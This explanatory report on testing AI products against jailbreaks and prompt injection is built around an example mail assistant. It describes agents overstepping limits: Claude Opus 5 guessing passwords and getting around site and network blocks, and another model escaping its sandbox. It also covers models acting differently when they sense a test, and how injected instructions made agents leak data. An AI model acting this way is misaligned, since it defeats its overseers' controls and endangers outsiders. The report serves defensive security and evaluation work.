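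The two products that withstood the tests did so in different ways. When the team sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's filters stopped every one before Fable 5 could respond. OpenAI's filters let nearly all the chemical requests through, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused them. Since all the test requests were harmful, the comparison doesn't measure how often either product rejects harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores products on both how well they block harmful requests and how often they reject harmless ones.

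The attacker in all these tests is the user. For the mail assistant, the results are therefore relevant to a dishonest employee who asks it for forbidden help, but not to a stranger who sends a hostile email.

### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

For the two products it broke, FAR.AI calculated the average cost of a universal jailbreak by dividing its spending on the random search by the number found. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5, with 63 jailbreaks, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18, which implies total spending of about $3,650 and $5,000 respectively. These totals cover use of the models but not the work of building the tools, which FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has.

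That division is impossible when the search finds nothing, so FAR.AI used the rule of three to calculate a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, for example, the upper limit on the share of working combinations is about three in 1,000, so an attacker who picks at random would need to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying that by the cost of testing one combination gives the lower bound. In FAR.AI's model, the attacker screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. The model also adjusts for jailbreaks that are minor variations on each other.

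The bound of $14,200 depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled, even if the products had not changed. The bound therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is more secure than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The bound is also on the average cost, and some attackers will spend less than average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that an attacker "would likely need to spend more than $14,000" on this kind of search. But if the share of working combinations were exactly at the upper limit, an attacker would have a 63% chance of finding one before spending that much.

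More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they were too expensive to run on such a scale, but acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust products. A product therefore has at least as many weaknesses as FAR.AI found, and an attacker who adapts might get into Fable 5 for less than $14,200. FAR.AI cautions in its announcement that the clean results are not "a certificate of safety."

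Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, from around the time of GPT-5, supports this caution. It reports a 100% success rate in jailbreaking leading models, although the attacks had become much harder to develop. FAR.AI's bad results are more conclusive than its good ones. The bad results show that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked protection against known kinds of attack that two competitors already resisted.

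### How the choice of test changes the result

A product can refuse every harmful request in a plain test and still have almost no resistance to attack. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, and it refused all of them. They then tried three simple jailbreaks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

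Somebody had already published the most successful of the three attacks on social media, for the previous DeepSeek model. It worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Anyone who claims that a reported attack no longer works should therefore test it again whenever the model is replaced. DeepSeek could block the attack in its own online service, but it cannot repair the copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

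Rankings also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with attacks spread over several turns. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 in longer conversations, and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in longer conversations. The success rate of longer attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on, in which the model works through a problem before answering. A buyer who doesn't know whether a supplier uses this mode can't tell which result applies.

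### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a company could employ. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models, has run 19 since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. Participants are not told which models they are attacking. In the latest competition, held in November 2026 with 24 models, attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

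Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also shows how unevenly success was distributed. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, an overall success rate of 2.8% per attempt. About three-quarters of them never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 breaks each. An average over all participants is therefore a poor guide to what the best of them could do to the mail assistant.

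Gray Swan also runs benchmarks on new models and keeps the contents private so that developers can't train on them. In its November results for requests about chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because an occasional attack on one request may succeed against a product that has no weakness that works on three-quarters of the requests in a domain.

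### Prompt injection against Claude Opus 5

Tests of prompt injection measure the risk from a stranger who emails an AI assistant. Anthropic published results from several in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the new model's tests. One uses 1,130 attacks that participants in a public competition developed against leading models. The attacks try to make an agent do irreversible damage, such as sending out private data, in 28 scenarios.

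An attacker with one attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The observed 20.0% is lower, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios, while others are hard to break even with repeated attempts.

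The choice between counting attempts and counting scenarios matters even more in Anthropic's coding test. An attacking program had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. The 0.56% therefore understates the risk for an agent that handles one of those 13 tasks. When Anthropic added a filter that inspects incoming material for injected instructions, the figures fell to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios.

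Anthropic describes the conditions as generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts without getting caught. However, the attacking program practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. Earlier system cards included a live bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the Opus 5 bounty was not ready when its system card came out.

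In a separate test of web browsing, attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 ran without additional protection, and in none when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which screen both incoming content and the agent's actions. If the scenarios are treated as independent, zero successes in 129 scenarios supports an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which such attackers could succeed.

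The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted some of these figures in a blog post, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), and commented that prevention is impossible in general but improving in specific cases. The improvement is well supported, but the claim of general impossibility goes further than the impossibility proofs for filters, which concern specially constructed models and leave room for other designs.

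Anthropic has dropped an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Testers can still use such a benchmark to detect that a new model is worse, but they can no longer use it to tell which of two good models is better.

### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

A single reported jailbreak can have large consequences even when experts disagree about how serious it is. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefence partners, and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

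Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that made Fable 5 look for flaws in software. It called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. Before the release, government bodies, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

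The government's concern is understandable, even without a detailed public explanation. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use. A method that gets past them might also work for something worse.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June, when the government lifted the restrictions. Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several of them found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

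Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Public access resumed on 1 July, and FAR.AI tested the repaired product two weeks later.

The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about what the finding meant. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the method could have obtained from Fable 5 before the repair. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome because one of its products was off the market. The episode showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail to block this kind of request, but it did not show that anyone had found a universal jailbreak.

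### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Ordinary software has an agreed scale for such disputes, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
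- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the method into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the method?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the level is 0, whatever the other answers are.

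A rating can therefore change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated 0.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also score at or near the bottom. But a careful researcher may demonstrate a jailbreak only on old, harmless flaws, so a reviewer who scores just that demonstration could give a dangerous method a 0. Reviewers would need to try the method on harder tasks before rating it. The draft also came from one of the parties to the dispute, though other companies are helping to develop it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar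 scale in November.

### What bounties and incident reports leave out

After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic invited researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The developer can fix the flaw described in a confirmed report and test every later version for it.

Vulnerability reports are a poor basis for estimating how often attacks succeed, because people rarely report failed attempts. Gray Swan can calculate success rates only because it records every attempt. A month without reports may mean only that few people looked, or that someone who found a flaw chose to sell it instead of reporting it. A programme's rules also affect what people report. Anthropic's programme excludes methods that make Claude reveal its system prompts, which Anthropic publishes anyway, so a lack of such reports is not evidence about whether the methods work.

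Incidents in real use have a similar gap. Roughly,

reported incidents = successful attacks × share noticed × share reported.

Suppose a supplier reports 12 leaks in a year. If it noticed half of all leaks and reported half of those, there were about 48. If it noticed only one in twenty and still reported half of those, there were about 480. Reported incidents may rise simply because the supplier has started keeping better records, and a supplier that keeps no records can truthfully say it knows of no leaks.

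The gap is widest for attackers who take care to stay hidden, such as spies. The owner can narrow it by keeping logs and placing false passwords in some mailboxes, since any attempt to use one shows that it has leaked. Anthropic decided to keep customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and says it has lost some goodwill as a result.

Monitoring gives better figures because it counts ordinary use as well as failures. Anthropic's monitors, which mostly covered its own staff's use of Opus 5, flagged attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. This rate excludes any attempts the monitors missed.

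### When a model recognises a test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Let r be the share of test cases that it recognises, a its failure rate on those, and b its failure rate on the rest. The measured rate is

ra + (1 − r)b.

If the mail assistant recognises 95% of the test emails as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 1% of the others, the measured failure rate is 0.05%. The owner would conclude that the second claim, fewer than one success in a thousand, easily holds. If the assistant mistakes none of the real attacks for tests, its failure rate in use will be 1%, twenty times as high.

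If a model rarely mentions that it may be in a test, that is weak evidence that it takes its tests for real use. Opus 5 mentioned this less often than three other recent Claude models, and Anthropic does not know why. But examination of Opus 5's internal states detected cases in which it took account of a possible grader without mentioning it.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as training. In one case, Opus 5 fetched a web page in a way its instructions prohibited. Anthropic applied a tool that translates the model's internal states into words, and the results suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see the action, although it was not in training. Such readings are indirect and may be wrong.

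The owner of the mail assistant could check whether signs of a test affect its behaviour by sending the same attack to two mailboxes. One would have obvious signs of a test, such as a user called Test Person and only three messages. The other would resemble an employee's real mailbox. If the assistant leaks more often from the realistic mailbox, ordinary tests underestimate how often it leaks. If the rates are equal, the signs probably made little difference, but the assistant may have recognised both mailboxes as artificial.

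### Keeping a test from harming outsiders

Realistic tests can be dangerous because an agent with real tools can affect systems whose owners never agreed to take part. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service, tried common passwords, and eventually got back in by a route that somebody had left open. In other evaluations, Opus 5 tried to get around a block on certain websites. According to FAR.AI's announcement, another developer's experimental model combined several software flaws to escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

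All of these models caused trouble without a hostile user, and telling an agent to stay within the test is clearly not enough. For the mail assistant, the testers should use a copy of the mail system that accepts outgoing messages but never delivers them. They should also use invented accounts and passwords, and a network that blocks every outside connection.

Isolating the test network makes the test less realistic, and an assistant that can't reach any real website may recognise that it is being tested. Testers can reduce this problem by putting copies of common sites and services inside the network. If some tests still need the live internet, the testers should limit the assistant to services whose owners have agreed, and have someone watching who can stop the run.

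## Tests of the software around the model

Isolating a test network limits the harm an agent can do during a test, and engineers can apply the same idea to the finished product. They assume that the model's output may be anything an attacker wants, and use ordinary code to limit what that output can cause. This works even if nobody understands the model, and people can read the code, test it and sometimes prove it correct. The guiding principle of *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action.

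### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor checks each step that a program is about to take and stops the program before it breaks a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce, several years before the paper on hyperproperties with Clarkson. A rule has to meet three conditions:

- Each run passes or fails by itself, without comparison with other runs.
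- Nothing that happens later can make up for a violation.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if every violation can be identified at a definite point in a single run. "The assistant never sends mail outside the approved list" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by checking each message's addresses before the message is sent. "The assistant's replies reveal nothing about a secret" is a hyperproperty, which means that checking it requires comparing several runs, so a monitor that observes only the current run cannot enforce exactly that rule. Such a monitor also cannot enforce "every customer eventually gets a reply", because a reply could always come later.

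Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by stopping the assistant. One example is "Every customer gets a reply within an hour", because the hour can still pass without a reply after the assistant has stopped.

When a monitor cannot enforce the rule that the owner wants, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. In Schneider's example, a program may not send anything after it has read a file. To enforce this, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. The rule keeps the file's contents out of any message, but it also blocks harmless messages.

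In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a computer proof checker to establish what a similar rule achieves for AI agents. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could use. Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Suppose the agent may send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by using an injection to extract the calendar, since a polite request would have worked too, but does gain something by using one to extract a password-reset code. Dongol proved that once the tools are gone, injections let an attacker learn only what the attacker could also have learned from the imaginary agent.

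The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, that each injection causes a single tool call, and that secrets do not affect when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof doesn't show that the agent is useful. Dongol points out that a monitor that denied every request would pass. A mail assistant also has to read mail before it can answer it.

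### Separating the plan from the mail

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that let an agent do more after it has read untrusted text. The table covers all of them except context minimisation, which deals mainly with malicious text in the user's own request. In that design, the system deletes the request before the model writes its answer.

| Design | How it works | What a hostile email could still do |
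|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any mail | Change the text of a message that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one email misjudged |
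| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the mail | Corrupt the reading model's answers |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the values that the program handles |

In the dual-model design, the planning model never sees the reading model's answers, but it can pass them to a tool. If a hostile email gets the reading model to return the wrong address, the assistant will write to that address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

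1. The planning model sees the request but no mail. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The reading model finds an address in the email. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model, and tags it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
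4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the action and the tags. If the address is not one that the user trusts, the policy blocks the message or asks the user.

A hostile email cannot add a step such as "forward all mail", because the program is written before the reading model opens the email. The tags also record who may read each value, so a policy can stop the assistant from sending a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

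CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. It turns the program into a simplified model with a finite number of states and checks every path through that model against rules such as "a direct message never goes to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the path and tries to repair the program. Because the check examines all the ways the program could continue, it can also handle requirements that no monitor can enforce, such as "every incident ticket eventually gets closed". The simplified model includes paths that the real program cannot take, so the check may reject some safe programs.

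### Results on AgentDojo and the tasks that fail

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, with comparable performance on the tasks themselves. However, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL and similar designs reduce task completion by up to 30%.

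In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents that give each other instructions, and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The attacks were a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds to that model. CaMeL's design is better evidence of its security than the score, because even a better-worded attack can't add a step to the program.

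The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited the boundary between agents. In a demonstration with three CaMeL agents, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. It summarised them and pasted the summary into its instructions to an agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treated everything it received as its user's request, so it planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues then changed the software so that agents pass untrusted data separately from instructions, and no attack succeeded. They had switched off CaMeL's policies for these tests. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the extra email even without the change.

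CaMeL agents fail some tasks because the planning model writes the program before it has seen any data. If an email shows that another file is needed, an ordinary agent can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allows for that. It also cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because untrusted text would then determine its actions. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Some programs continued with data for the wrong machine or date because the planning model had not included a check for this.

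The problem is worse for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs averaging about 40 branches, to cover what might appear on the screen. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also steer an agent down a branch already in the program, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

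### The mail assistant's rule and its tests

The engineers begin by listing what the mail assistant's account can do. It can read and search the mailbox, move messages to the junk folder, write summaries for the screen and send replies. Suppose they find that it can also forward messages, attach files, send calendar invitations and set up automatic forwarding. The assistant doesn't need the last two, so they remove those permissions.

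They then write the rule. Let L be the approved list, and let R(m) be the set of addresses to which a message m would go, including open and hidden copies. The mail gateway, a program outside the assistant, sends m only if

R(m) ⊆ L.

Only an administrator can change L, and the assistant's computer can't connect to any other mail server. A gateway can apply this rule because sending is a distinct action with named recipients. If the assistant worked by clicking on a screen, a monitor might receive only the coordinates of each click, which don't show whether the click sends or deletes a message.

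Schneider warns that such a rule works only if it covers every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitored program must also be unable to alter the monitor. Most of the tests therefore look for ways around the gateway, or for messages that it misreads:

- Malformed addresses, such as two addresses in one field, an approved name in front of an unapproved address, or letters from another alphabet that look like English ones.
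- Replies to a message whose reply address differs from the sender's address.
- Forwarded messages, and group addresses that include outsiders. The gateway can look up the members of the firm's own groups, but it can't tell whether an approved person's mailbox automatically passes mail on to someone else.
- Attachments that contain another message with its own recipients, and links to shared files, which might give outsiders access without any mail reaching them.
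- Breakdowns, such as a missing list or a change to the list between the check and the sending. The gateway should send nothing if it can't complete the check.

For all of these tests, the testers can replace the language model with a simple program that makes millions of requests, both sensible and absurd, because the engineers assume that the model may request anything. They also have a reliable way to judge the results, which testers of the model usually lack. A test server records every outgoing message, and any message to an address that is not on the list is a failure. As a positive control, the engineers can plant faults in copies of the gateway, such as a failure to check Bcc addresses, and see whether the tests find them.

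The code that compares an address with the list of allowed recipients is only a few lines long, so a programmer could prove it correct for every possible input. But the proof would not help if the gateway and the mail server parsed a malformed address differently. It would be safer for the assistant to choose recipients from the list by number and for the gateway to fill in the addresses, so that no address written by the model reaches the mail server.

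The engineers should keep running the tests after release. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025), which describes Google's methods, argues that even strong controls need continual checks that they work as intended.

### What the rule still allows

The gateway checks a message's recipients but not its content, so a hostile email could still make the assistant send false payment details to the accounts department. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a hostile email makes an assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action. If the list of allowed recipients includes customers or suppliers, any of them could be the attacker, and the gateway would not stop the assistant from sending them private mail. A user who reads every reply could still miss private text encoded in invisible characters.

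Tags that record who may read each piece of data would help, but they can miss indirect leaks. In one of Dongol's cases, a program asks the reading model a question about a private note and sends "1" or "0" depending on the answer. Neither number is private, so the tag check allows both, but the recipient learns something about the note. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also tags values with the conditions that control them, but the code that applies the tags can contain faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these indirect dependencies.

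Tags also have to last as long as the data. If the assistant saves notes from an email and later treats them as trusted, an instruction planted in the email can take effect days later. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that keeps the tags attached to data from one request to the next.

The rule does not cover what the assistant shows its user. A summary could falsely say that the bank has a new phone number, and the user might call it. The display program could also leak private text through image URLs, so it needs its own rule against fetching anything from outside.

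Finally, the owner may want to let users approve messages to addresses not on the list, but people who have to approve many messages may stop reading them. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Dongol shows that if a user approves sending a message but not its exact content, an injected instruction can make the system send something else under that approval. The user should therefore approve the exact text and recipients, and the gateway should accept nothing else.

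### Agents that need broad permissions

One objection is that a useful agent needs broad permissions, because people want an assistant that can write to new customers, act on what it reads and deal with surprises. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept much of this. They think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend agents with narrower tasks.

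Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison exaggerates how much such protection reduces an agent's usefulness. An unprotected agent often has to ask a person before it does anything important, so they counted the tasks that agents completed without asking. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks by itself, while their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia tracks untrusted data, takes the rules into account when it plans, and needs approval only for actions that break a rule. This is a good answer only for owners who would otherwise require approvals.

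Prudentia can also ask its user to vouch for a whole email. If the email lists ten errands, the user approves once instead of ten times. But one careless approval would also authorise an eleventh errand that an attacker had hidden in the email. No attack on Prudentia succeeded in AgentDojo, but this result assumes that people reject every harmful request.

For the mail assistant, the objection is strongest if it has to answer strangers. The owner could give that job to a separate assistant that sees only the stranger's message and the firm's public documents, and that can reply only to the sender. It might write something foolish, but it couldn't leak private mail because it would have no access to it. If answering strangers requires a search of private mail, this won't work, and the owner has to choose between approving each reply and accepting the risk of a leak.

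### The fifth claim

The owner has good grounds to claim that the assistant cannot send mail outside an approved list. The claim depends on the gateway's code, the network settings and the administrator who keeps the list, not on how the model behaves.

A more exact version would be: "The assistant can send mail only through our gateway, and on 1 December the gateway's list contained these 140 addresses." The owner could support this with a code review, the network settings, the test results and the share of planted faults that the tests found. The engineers would have to repeat this work whenever someone gives the assistant a new tool or changes the mail system, but not when the supplier replaces the model.

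## Surveys of testing practice and the written assurance case

Most of the tests described so far come from research projects or large laboratories, whose staff wanted to find out how well testing can work. Surveys show that testing in ordinary practice is narrower, and that reports often omit information a buyer would need to interpret the results.

### What safety benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks that measure harm from AI systems and finds that 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers defined in advance, for instance with a list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk, and five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually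 ignore. Only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

Scoring is similarly narrow. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result is a pass rate, so leaking a lunch invitation counts the same as leaking the payroll. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. About two-thirds of the benchmarks test single messages, although Cisco's tests showed how much weaker some models become in longer conversations. Only 72 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

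Yu and colleagues recommend combining a failure rate with an estimate of how often the dangerous situation occurs in real use. If an assistant obeys 2% of hostile emails, a firm that receives ten such emails a month should expect 0.2 successful attacks a month, and a firm that receives 1,000 should expect 20. This assumes that real attacks succeed as often as those in the benchmark, but attackers who adapt would probably succeed more often. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin for such differences between tests and real use, as engineers do when they design a bridge for more than its expected load.

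### What red teams do and disclose

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined 104 research papers and six early red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Only half of the published accounts included specific examples of what the testers had found, and none gave the full cost. Paid members of the public had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with risks where they succeeded easily, so harder attacks may have gone untested.

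The paper concludes that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. It still calls such tests necessary, though perhaps insufficient. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further, arguing that testing cannot deliver the guarantees policymakers want and that companies fill the gap with visible routines and public commitments. Those routines and commitments may explain why people accept the companies' claims, but the test findings still have value. Findings can also have immediate consequences, as in 2026, when a single reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

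Testers' findings depend partly on what they are told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 exercises and methods, with instructions ranging from one sentence to more than 500 words. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises to cover three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. An attacking model used the resulting 45 versions to produce attacks on five target models.

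Broad instructions sometimes worked better than precise ones. When the instructions called for physical harm in general, 13.9% of the attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded, compared with about 5% when they named a more specific harm, probably because the model has stronger safeguards on those topics. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. This second comparison is much less reliable, because the presence of examples depended on which of the five original texts was used, and those texts differed in many other ways.

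Whatever the exact figures, an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", in the paper's words. If the mail assistant's testers were told to look for unauthorised messages and report no leaks through picture addresses, that is not evidence that there are none. The owner should publish the testers' instructions, or at least a description of them, with the results.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test AI systems or are closely involved in testing them. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews pointed to resistance and inertia within organisations, and to risks for vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release. The sample is small and the study is mainly about harmful content, but inexperience and organisational resistance would weaken security testing as well.

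Even when developers test their models, they document them unevenly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. More than 90% covered the technical categories, but the categories most important for safety often appeared in fewer than half. A buyer can't tell from a missing section whether the developer skipped the test or withheld the result.

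### How access limits outside testers

Independent testers have less reason than a developer to overlook a fault, but they depend on the developer for access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), they typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time. As a result, they may miss some of the model's dangerous abilities or overestimate others.

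Suppose that a filter screens every message before it reaches a model. Testers send 1,000 attacks and none succeeds. They can't tell whether the model would have resisted the attacks without the filter. If the developer switches off the filter and 900 of the same attacks succeed, the testers know that a single way around the filter would expose the product.

OpenAI has let testers at the UK AI Security Institute work with selected protections switched off, use models with some guardrails removed, and read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic let British and American government testers see the scores its filters gave their attacks, so the testers could tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to success. Anthropic also says that long collaborations uncover more complex faults than single evaluations do.

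These accounts come from the companies that granted the access. To measure the benefit of access, the same team would have to test similar products with and without it. More access does not always produce a stronger attack, and some attacks that used a model's weights had poor results. But it lets testers find out which protection failed, or which one the system's security depends on.

Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Supporting outsiders takes staff time, and they could leak proprietary information, although *Expanding External Access* considers this unlikely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a broader "transparency-security trade-off", in which openness helps people hold a developer to account but may also help attackers.

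### The argument that AI has no security meter

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that no benchmark score can tell an owner how secure an AI system is. One reason is that published benchmarks often end up in training data. Another is that they measure narrow performance, while security is a property of the whole system. The institute cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

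Gary McGraw, who co-founded the institute, says in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) that today's benchmarks tend to measure how well an AI system performs security tasks, not how secure the system itself is. A model could be very good at finding flaws in other people's code and still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the field focused on one common programming error and on penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. Over the next three decades, engineers also learned to analyse source code and to review a system's design for weaknesses. They later began to measure firms' security practices with the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). According to its publisher, Black Duck, the latest edition documents 128 activities observed across more than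 100 firms.

Design review would help the mail assistant's owner. For example, a diagram of every program that handles a summary would expose the picture leak. McGraw helped create BSIMM and so has an interest in this version of history, but others find the argument persuasive. Bruce Schneier called it a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026).

A firm could carry out all 128 activities in BSIMM and still release an assistant with a serious flaw, so a good process does not show that the product is secure. BSIMM also records what firms do without measuring whether it works. If Herley is right that observation gives defenders no reason to drop a measure, some common activities may achieve nothing. Researchers could test whether the activities help by comparing how many serious flaws independent testers find in products from firms that do many of them and firms that do few. Evidence about process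 is most useful where tests cannot help, as with hidden triggers.

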